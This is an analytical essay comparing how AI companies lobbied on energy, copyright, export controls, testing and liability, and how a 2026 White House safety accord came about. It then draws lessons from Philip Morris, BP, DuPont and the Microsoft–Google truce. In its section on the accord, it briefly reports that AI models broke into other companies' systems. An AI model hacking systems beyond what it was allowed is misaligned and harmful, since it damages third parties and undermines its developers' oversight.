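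| Copyright | Treat training as fair use | – | Treat training as fair use | Executive order declaring training fair use | Access to publicly funded data | Three of five |
| Export policy | More countries free of chip limits | Tighter chip limits | Lighter burden on cloud companies | No limits on open models | More countries free of chip limits | Little |
| Testing | Voluntary federal testing | Federal testing, compulsory if risks prove serious | Voluntary federal testing | – | Support for the federal standards institute | Most accept a federal role |
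| Liability | Protection for companies that join the federal program | – | None for misuse by customers | – | – | Two of five |

The companies came closest to agreement on energy. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and it wanted a national target of 50 gigawatts for the AI industry. Google cited a forecast that demand from AI data centers worldwide would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI also wanted financial help, and Lehane proposed tax credits, loans and government commitments to buy computing power. He also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to give priority to data centers' orders for gas turbines and transformers.

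Each company wanted the government to buy more AI, preferably the kind that company makes. Meta recommended open models. Google asked officials to rely less on "insecure legacy vendors" and to fight anticompetitive licensing and bundling, a request probably aimed at Microsoft. Anthropic wanted the administration to find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to that work.

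OpenAI complained that security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months in government and one to three months in business. It proposed a faster route, and one of its suggested criteria was that the supplier have its own model in the top 20 on a recognized test. A start-up that built its product on someone else's model would fail that criterion, however good its security was.

On copyright, the companies' requests differed more than their interests did. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted protection for training under fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Anthropic's submission did not mention the subject, although authors were already suing it over the books it had used in training, so it too stood to benefit from that protection. Whatever its reason for silence, it could have gained from its rivals' success without joining an unpopular campaign,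 as in Olson's account of free riding.

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also all cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to support their requests. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's success to justify policies they already wanted. OpenAI warned that the race with China would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones lost fair use. The writer, who disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, called that claim absurd. Anthropic used DeepSeek to argue that the government needed to be able to test foreign models. According to Platformer, the word "safety" appeared once in each of OpenAI's and Google's submissions, never in Meta's, and in Anthropic's only in the name of the federal AI Safety Institute.

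### How the requests fared by 2026

The administration published its plan in July 2025 and granted much of what the companies agreed on. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many recommendations reflected the company's submission, and it praised the promise of faster permits for data centers and energy. It still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. OpenAI (2025) also welcomed the plan in an October letter and asked for more help with energy.

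Energy later became a political problem for the whole industry. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge to cover their data centers' energy needs without passing the cost to consumers. BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge* quotes Trump as saying data centers "need some PR help". The nonbinding pledge evidently didn't satisfy the voters who rejected the industry's position on local ballot measures that November.

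The government also became a bigger customer. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, announced an arrangement making Meta's Llama models easier for every department to use (GSA, 2025). In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months earlier, which shows that a company could want the government to buy more AI and still lose the sale to a rival.

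By June 2026, the companies no longer agreed on testing. An executive order that month set up a 30-day review in which security agencies could see powerful models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the review was voluntary and gave the government no power to block a model. OpenAI and Google had requested something close to this in 2025. But Anthropic was by then asking Congress to let the government block dangerous models, and OpenAI soon endorsed compulsory audits.

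Google moved partway toward Anthropic's position. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published that June, proposed an organization that could set standards for frontier models and verify that developers had security practices and incident plans before a public release. A year earlier, Google had asked only for voluntary evaluations. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release.

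OpenAI still wanted protection from liability in 2026, when it backed the Illinois bill that Anthropic opposed. Anthropic, which had earlier been silent on liability, had begun defending the use of state lawsuits.

### Which requests would benefit the public?

Nearly every request on these lists would help the company that made it. Some would also create value for other people, while others would mostly move money or risk from one group to another.

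Government testing is the easiest of these requests to justify as a public benefit. A federal agency that can tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon protects people who have never bought an AI product, and no single developer has much reason to pay for that protection. Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted intelligence agencies to warn them about spies and hackers. Such warnings would save the companies some money on security, but everyone is safer if a hostile government can't steal a powerful model.

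Faster permits are harder to classify. Households may also benefit if the permits add cheap power to the grid, but they could pay more if the permits mainly let data centers take existing power. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its submission, noting that somebody has to agree to pay higher electricity bills for new transmission lines. The companies' later pledge on energy costs would address the problem if they kept it.

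The tax credits and loans OpenAI requested are more clearly transfers from taxpayers. They would be worth the money if the country needed data centers that private investors refused to finance, but OpenAI wrote in the same submission that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested. Giving data centers priority for turbines would move them ahead of hospitals, factories and utilities that had ordered the same equipment, and would not increase the supply of turbines, at least at first.

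Declaring that training is fair use would transfer money from authors and publishers to developers, who would no longer need licenses that a court might otherwise have required. The public could still gain from better and cheaper models. Google had a good point about scientific papers, since negotiating with every owner might cost more than the licenses were worth. That argument is much weaker for a large publisher or film studio, which can negotiate one license for thousands of works. More than 400 Hollywood figures asked Trump to leave copyright protection alone.

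Protecting AI developers from liability would shift risk to others. Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in building or using an AI system should be responsible for it, and that a developer often can't see what customers do with its model. This rule is sensible when, for example, a hospital ignores the developer's instructions. But the developer usually decides which dangerous requests a model will refuse, and Google flatly said in its submission that developers should not bear responsibility for misuse. If a customer with no money used a model to cause a catastrophe, the victims or taxpayers would bear the loss.

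The companies' most widely shared requests, on energy and government purchasing, were mixed. Only some of the companies made the requests that most clearly shifted money or risk, though any large developer would have benefited if those requests had succeeded.

### Lobbyists and trade associations

Lobbying disclosures do not show how much the companies spent on these joint requests, because the reports do not divide spending by issue. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, but that total also covers children's safety, privacy and antitrust. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million that year. Issue One found that Anthropic was outspending OpenAI by the first quarter of 2026. Both companies still spent far less on lobbying than the $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action.

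Trade associations make the reports even harder to interpret. TechNet (2025) told the White House that its members included many of the leading AI developers, and OpenAI has been a member. In the same submission, it asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. In 2026 it objected to the outside audits in Illinois's SB 315, although OpenAI had endorsed the bill.

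A company in that position may be acting in good faith. An association speaks for dozens of members, most of which had no part in writing the company's endorsement, and a member may stay for the association's work on taxes or immigration. OpenAI's plan for matching state laws is compatible with TechNet's complaint that auditors had no national standard to apply. But the arrangement is convenient for the company, and its endorsement would be more convincing if the company quit the association or publicly asked it to stay neutral.

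Some joint organizations work on safety rather than seek favors. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that rival developers fund, works on shared practices for managing national security risks. Its *FMF Response* (2025) offered the White House expertise in managing those risks. Cooperation among competitors on safety research can clearly help the public, but a body like this also lets the industry write the practices that regulators may later adopt.

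For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts feared that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. The way of influencing policy they mentioned most often was agenda-setting (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13). The study records what experts believed before the AI super PACs existed and does not measure how often companies succeeded.

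Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, argues that Google presents its June proposal as a middle path, but that the proposal determines which harms the debate should be about. This is the agenda-setting that Wei's experts described. It also suggests a limit to what rivalry can do for the public, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can disagree sharply about who should test for biological weapons and still leave out other harms, such as errors or lost jobs. Anthropic is a partial exception on jobs, since it asked the administration in 2025 to measure AI's effects on the labor market.

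### Chips and the European code

The companies disagreed about export policy from the start. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could import. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) found that the big AI companies all wanted changes but disagreed about which ones. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier, where they could build data centers without a cap. Google disliked the whole rule because it burdened American cloud companies.

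Anthropic wanted stricter limits. Countries in the middle tier could order, without a review, up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, and Anthropic thought smugglers might exploit this. It also asked the government to stop sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The H20 was worse than the H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Anthropic said that generating text had become essential to improving frontier models.

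Nvidia's interests were directly opposed to Anthropic's. After Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". The administration blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip that April and reversed itself in July, so each company got what it wanted for a while.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to want the controls, because they slow its Chinese competitors. It also uses chips from Google and Amazon, so a quarrel with Nvidia is less risky for it than for a developer that buys only from Nvidia. But the dispute continued even after Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A company that only wanted good terms from its suppliers would have kept quiet. Either a desire for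 protection from Chinese rivals or concern about China's government could explain why Anthropic spoke out.

Even here, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources to enforce whatever export controls existed. Better enforcement hurts smugglers and does little harm to the three companies.

The companies split differently over the European Union's code of practice. The code, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

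OpenAI and Google signed a few months after asking Trump to resist European rules. A company can lobby against a rule and still take the easiest way of complying with it, so a signature is weak evidence of support. Meta refused to sign but is still regulated, because the act applies to developers whether or not they sign. xAI's choice is the most informative, because it accepted duties on catastrophic risk and rejected those on copyright. That fits Musk's support for SB 1047, and it also kept xAI out of the chapter most likely to restrict its training data.

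### The White House accord

The companies came closest to a formal joint position on September 29, 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI's parent SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The accord came after the disclosures that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

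In the one-page document, the signers agreed to try to stop their models from hacking other systems and to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behaved as their designers intended. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

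Greg Brockman attended for OpenAI. In 2025, he and his wife had given a combined $25 million of their own money to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Amodei, whom the president's supporters distrusted, got the same terms as OpenAI in this document.

A government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, began work in October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines:

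- By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.
- Also by the end of the year, the companies are to publish a roadmap for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Chinese financial site 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) gives this deadline.
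- By the end of January 2027, they must have minimum standards for internal controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that dates for board reviews also fall in January.

Faisal notes that the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline. The administration could still punish a company through federal contracts and export orders, and Anthropic had suffered from both that year. A promise to this White House may therefore be more binding than it looks. But informal punishment depends on who is in favor, so officials could overlook a friendly company's missed deadline and use a similar lapse against a company they disliked.

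### A minimum or a truce?

The accord could raise the industry's minimum safety standard. A company that had no outside auditor will need one, and its rivals no longer have to fear that hiring one puts them at a disadvantage. This probably matters most for SpaceX and Nvidia, since the other four had already worked with outside evaluators. Microsoft and Amazon also train models but did not sign, so the minimum doesn't cover every large developer.

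If all six companies can say they have an auditor, having one will no longer distinguish a careful company from a careless one. They could still compete on how much the auditor can see and publish, as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to do in September.

OpenAI's narrower agreements with its assessors that November are concerning because the accord was easier for the company to satisfy than Altman's own pledge. If other companies do the same, the accord will act as a ceiling on voluntary safety measures, even though it allows them to do more.

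The accord also helps all the signers if it leads Congress to delay a law. David Sacks, still one of Trump's advisers on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei called it only "a start", and the text allows for later laws or regulations. OpenAI had endorsed compulsory federal audits two weeks before it signed. So neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly agreed to accept voluntary terms in place of legislation.

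The auditors the six companies choose by December 31 will be better evidence than their signatures. Each company has good reason to criticize a competitor for hiring a weak auditor, unless its own is no better. If none of them ever does, either all the auditors are good or the companies prefer not to raise the issue.

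## Earlier industries in which one company broke with the rest

The White House accord is barely two months old, and the first open split among frontier developers over a safety law dates only from August 2024. That record is too short to show whether a split or a truce will last. Four older cases have much longer records. Microsoft and Google attacked each other through regulators, made peace, and then fell out again. In the other three, a leading company broke with its industry: Philip Morris over tobacco regulation, BP over climate change, and DuPont over chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

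### The truce between Microsoft and Google

Microsoft used to complain often and loudly to American and European antitrust regulators about Google's search business (Zeman, 2016, *Google and Microsoft Make Nice, Drop Regulatory Complaints*). It also ran "Scroogled" ads that accused Google of scanning people's email to sell advertising. Google complained to the European Commission in 2012 that Microsoft and Nokia were using patents against Android, Google's phone software.

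In April 2016 Microsoft and Google agreed to withdraw all their regulatory complaints against each other. They had settled 18 patent cases the previous September, according to Reuters' *Microsoft and Google Withdraw All Regulatory Complaints Against Each Other* (2016). They also promised to try to resolve future disputes themselves before going to governments, AppleInsider reported in *Google & Microsoft agree to global ceasefire in regulatory battles*.

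The contest model predicts a truce like this between two large companies whose spending mostly cancels out. Its value to the public is less clear. *Microsoft and Google make regulatory peace treaty* (2016) notes that the truce came days after the European Union charged Google with abusing Android's dominance. Microsoft said it would take no position on those charges, so regulators lost a critic that understood Google's business well. The Commission still fined Google more than €4 billion over Android in 2018, which suggests that an agency with its own investigators can enforce the rules despite a truce between the companies it regulates.

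The truce lasted about five years. Early in 2021, Microsoft publicly backed an Australian plan to make Google and Facebook pay news publishers. Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and Microsoft offered its own, Bing, as a replacement. Google accused Microsoft of opportunism. The companies let the agreement expire that spring. In 2024 Google filed a complaint with the European Commission about Microsoft's cloud licensing, and its 2025 request that the U.S. government fight anticompetitive licensing is probably part of the same dispute.

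Microsoft seems to have broken its truce with Google because it had more to gain in 2021 than in 2016. Its regulatory complaints had not won it much of the search market by 2016, so it gave up little by dropping them. In 2021 it had a chance to take over a whole country's searches if Google left. No court or agency was enforcing the truce, and the worst Google could do in response was to start complaining to regulators again.

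### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In 1999 the cigarette companies were still fighting in court to keep the Food and Drug Administration from regulating tobacco. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, then changed sides. Its parent company, Altria, told shareholders in its 2009 annual report that it had advocated federal regulation for the past eight years.

Philip Morris said it supported the legislation to remove uncertainty about the rules, according to Investor's Business Daily. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, Altria lawyer Mark Berlind said he believed this support would also strengthen Philip Morris's reputation as the "most responsible" cigarette maker as well as the largest.

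Philip Morris's internal files, made public through litigation, support Berlind's account. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan the company began in 1996 to restore its reputation, protect its political influence, recruit good staff and keep its customers. In a 1998 legal paper, the company proposed leaving it to the government to inform smokers about the risks of smoking. Glantz and colleagues think Philip Morris expected this to shift some of its liability. They are hardly neutral, since Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case against the industry, but the plan and the legal paper both came from the company.

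Philip Morris also knew that regulation might mislead smokers. Its market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005).

Philip Morris's rivals thought the bill would protect its lead. While the bill was before Congress, Philip Morris had about half of the American market, and its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, had about 28 percent, according to Investor's Business Daily. Limits on advertising and new products make it harder for a smaller brand to catch up. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", and a Morningstar analyst told Oneindia (2007) that Reynolds did not want its Camel brand stuck at a 10 percent share.

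Philip Morris was willing to pay for FDA regulation. In 2004 Congress was also considering a buyout of tobacco growers, and Reynolds supported a version, passed by the House, that would have given the growers $9.6 billion of taxpayers' money. Philip Morris offered to pay for the buyout if the bill included FDA regulation, according to Convenience Store News' *R.J. Reynolds Lobbies Against Tobacco Bill*. The offer shows how much the company valued regulation, but not why. It was less generous than it looks, because when every cigarette maker is charged, they can pass the cost on to smokers, and Reynolds said it would do so.

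Philip Morris also would not accept just any law. When talks over the bill collapsed in 2003, the company blamed a last-minute demand that the FDA be able to ban cigarettes. The head of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called that completely false and blamed loopholes that the industry wanted (Myers (2003), *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry*). The Senate passed a bill in 2004 and the House passed one in 2008 (Congressional Research Service (2009), *FDA Tobacco Regulation*), but the two chambers did not agree on one until June 2009.

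The 2009 act lets the FDA reduce nicotine but forbids it to eliminate nicotine or ban cigarettes. Products on the market by February 15, 2007 did not need the agency's approval, but most later ones did. States regained the power to regulate cigarette advertising, which Congress had taken away in 1965, but lost the power to set product standards. Glantz and colleagues think health groups settled for too little, because the terms dated from a time when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power.

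Reynolds, Lorillard and other manufacturers sued that summer to overturn parts of the law. Altria stayed out of the case (Snus News, 2009). In April 2015, however, Philip Morris USA joined Reynolds and Lorillard in suing the FDA (Philip Morris USA, 2015). They argued that the agency was violating their free speech by requiring advance approval of label changes (Reuters, *Tobacco companies sue U.S. FDA over label approvals*, 2015). In a follow-up case, a judge rejected that requirement but let the FDA review changes in the quantity of a product (Morgan Lewis, *Court Strikes FDA Preapproval for Tobacco Product Labeling Changes*).

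Six years after the law passed, Philip Morris had not turned against it, but the company and its former opponents wanted the same thing from the agency that enforced it. Few voters follow a dispute over who approves a label, so Philip Morris risked little of its new reputation by suing the agency.

Altria's later results partly bear out its rivals' fears. Philip Morris remained dominant under the law, although its share of the retail cigarette market fell from 50.9 percent in 2008 to 45.4 percent in early 2026, according to Altria (2026). The two figures come from different tracking services. Altria's tobacco businesses earned about 35 cents of operating income on each dollar of revenue after excise taxes in 2009, and its cigarettes and cigars earned about 65 cents in early 2026. It is hard to say how much the act contributed to this increase, because the company was already raising prices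 before Congress passed it.

The law that Philip Morris helped to write did not protect it from companies that ignore the rules. Its parent company, Altria, now warns investors about illicit disposable e-cigarettes made by such companies.

### BP and climate change

On May 19, 1997, BP's chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford University that there was a "discernible human influence on the climate". He thought it would be unwise to ignore the growing concern. A later study, quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *May 19, 1997* (2023), calls the speech a "major fissure" in the oil industry's position. Browne promised that BP would control its own emissions, pay for research and invest in alternative fuels, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

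The Los Angeles Times article *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry* quoted an unnamed industry figure as saying of the executive, "He's out of the church." The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, played down his speech. Environmentalists compared it to the cigarette maker Liggett's admission, two months earlier, that smoking causes cancer.

BP left the Global Climate Coalition, the largest industry group lobbying on climate policy, and Shell followed in 1998. The departures embarrassed the coalition but did not defeat it. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, and when the coalition later disbanded, it said it had achieved its goals.

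BP backed up its change by setting a target of cutting its own emissions to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010, and said in 2002 that it had already done so. But the target covered only BP's operations, not the far larger emissions from customers burning the fuel it sold. In 2000 the company adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", although it still made most of its money from petroleum.

When BP had to choose between oil profits and green investment, it did not keep to its new position. It left the solar business in 2011. In 2020 it promised to cut oil and gas production by 40 percent within ten years, but it reduced that target in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025, when it also raised spending on oil and gas. BP gave up the expensive part of its break with the industry, but it never went back to disputing climate science.

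### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, but lobbied for delay in the meantime. It later said it had seen no harm in waiting for better evidence because ozone loss was expected to be gradual.

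*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives the fullest account of what followed. Public concern destroyed much of the American market for CFCs in spray cans during the 1970s, leaving the industry with too many factories and thin profits. DuPont found several replacements, but they cost too much to compete. When public interest faded in the early 1980s and new studies predicted less ozone loss, the company stopped paying for research on replacements.

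Scientists announced in 1985 that they had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next summer, two DuPont scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost any assumption. That September, the company publicly supported international limits.

DuPont also had a commercial reason. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and its research skills gave it an advantage in making them. A refrigerator contains only a small amount of the chemical, so manufacturers could absorb the higher price. But they would not switch while CFCs were cheap and plentiful, and only governments could make CFCs scarce.

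DuPont wanted other companies to join it, so it waited for a trade group of producers and users, which it had helped found, to announce the new policy first. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and agreed only to limits that allowed some growth. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

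In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. DuPont later told a House committee that it had acted voluntarily and more than two years before the treaty required a phase-out. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect made the decision in 1986. A DuPont vice president argued for going first because another producer might otherwise get the credit.

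By then, both the science and DuPont's profits favored replacing CFCs, so it is hard to tell which motivated the company. Its behavior before and after is more informative. It had given up on substitutes when they looked unprofitable, and in 1990 it resisted limits on HCFCs, substitutes that also damaged ozone, though much less. It argued, fairly, that HCFCs were needed for the transition, but it also planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand with them. *Du Pont*, a critical study by Greenpeace, concludes that the company had always meant to control the replacement market.

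DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed some of the extra profit from the restricted supply of CFCs and limited HCFCs anyway. Electronics companies replaced DuPont's most profitable CFC with water-based cleaning or with processes that needed no cleaning. Yet DuPont never went back to defending CFCs. In 1991 its executives urged the government to speed up the phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

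DuPont moved first, but the split among the big companies ended within a few years, when its position became the industry's. Maxwell and Briscoe call the large producers joint winners, since fewer than half a dozen of them could make the new chemicals. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost out.

### What made the positions last

| | Profit from the new position | Binding law | Outside checks | Public attention | How long it lasted |
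| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Google | Lower legal costs | None | None | Little | About five years |
| Philip Morris | Protection for the leading brand | 2009 act | FDA review and the courts | Strong, and hostile to the industry | More than 20 years, with lawsuits over details |
| BP | Good publicity, but oil paid better | Little that bound it to its promises | Mostly its own reports | Rose and fell | The investment promises faded, more than once |
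| DuPont | Substitutes at much higher prices | Montreal Protocol and American law | Independent measurements of the atmosphere | Strong after 1985 | Permanently |

Four cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, especially since DuPont had all of them, so the history of each company is more useful than a count.

Public attention seems to start a change more reliably than it sustains one. DuPont looked for substitutes while people were worried about spray cans and stopped when the public lost interest. After 1987 the treaty replaced public attention as the incentive, because DuPont's customers now knew that CFCs would become scarce whether or not newspapers kept writing about ozone. No similar rule kept BP from changing course when investors wanted more oil.

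A law also removes a company's incentive to go back on its position. Without the Montreal Protocol, any producer that kept selling cheap CFCs could have taken customers from DuPont. Under the protocol, a company that wanted to return to CFCs would have had to persuade dozens of governments to allow it. But companies bound by a law may still oppose it. By the end of 2022, cigarette makers had delayed the graphic warnings required by the 2009 act for 13 years, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

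DuPont and Philip Morris kept supporting regulation after the praise had ended because they profited from it, whether or not they were sincere. The public also benefited greatly in DuPont's case, but the benefit in Philip Morris's case is disputed. A company's lasting support for regulation can therefore be a bad sign if it lasts because the company wrote the rule to suit itself.

There is less evidence on outside checks. Independent scientists could measure chlorine and ozone in the atmosphere, so governments did not have to rely on DuPont's account of the danger. Philip Morris's campaign shows why such checks are useful, because the company's support for regulation was very little evidence of its honesty. In 2006, while it was presenting itself as the responsible cigarette maker, a federal judge found that it and other tobacco companies had violated racketeering law and were likely to keep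 doing so.

A company can also keep its position after the split with its competitors has ended. DuPont still supported the ozone rules after its competitors had come to support them too, and Philip Morris still supported the tobacco act when it joined Reynolds in court. If AI companies follow the same course, Anthropic and OpenAI could both keep backing safety laws for years while increasingly agreeing on how officials should apply them.

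### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI changes much faster than any of these products. DuPont decided to stop making CFCs 14 years after the first scientific warning. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois law with outside audits about 14 months after it asked the federal government for relief from state safety rules. Companies that change positions this quickly may not have time to form habits or make investments based on them. AI rules can also go out of date sooner. CFCs are chemically the same as they were in 1987, but the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall every year. A company that can comply with a law cheaply today may also find compliance more expensive after the next generation of models.

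Philip Morris was far ahead in a shrinking industry, so it wanted a law that would keep the market roughly as it was. No AI developer has been that secure, since by one count the lead among business customers changed hands as recently as April 2026. This makes it riskier for an AI company to back a law just to protect its lead.

AI companies also lack an equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. A safety law would not let Anthropic replace Claude with a new product at five times the price. It might help a developer that already runs the required tests, but only until its rivals run them too. DuPont's profit from regulation was much larger and harder to copy, so commercial interest alone would probably not keep an AI company in favor of strict rules for as long as DuPont's case suggests.

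The harm in those industries was also easier to see than it is in AI. By 1986 satellites and ground stations had recorded the ozone hole, and doctors had been counting deaths from smoking for decades. The AI catastrophes that safety laws are meant to prevent have not happened. The break-in at Hugging Face got officials' attention, but one data theft is weak evidence about the chance of a disaster, and their attention may fade if nothing worse follows.

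BP's case is a particularly poor guide to AI because there are so few AI companies. The Global Climate Coalition had about 40 member companies and associations, which together represented more than 230,000 businesses, according to doc.surf's *Global Climate Coalition*. It could keep lobbying without BP. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so losing one would damage a joint position much more. The others could also more easily notice a defector, punish it or make it an offer.

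The tobacco and CFC industries also had few large producers, but those producers did not depend on one another as AI companies do. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all have money at stake in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to seek a truce with it. Reynolds never had such a reason to seek one with Philip Morris.

Outsiders also know far more about Philip Morris's motives than about those of any AI company. Researchers could compare its public statements with millions of pages of internal documents, but only because lawsuits forced the industry to release them, often decades after employees wrote them. Anthropic and OpenAI have released nothing comparable about why they supported or opposed particular bills.
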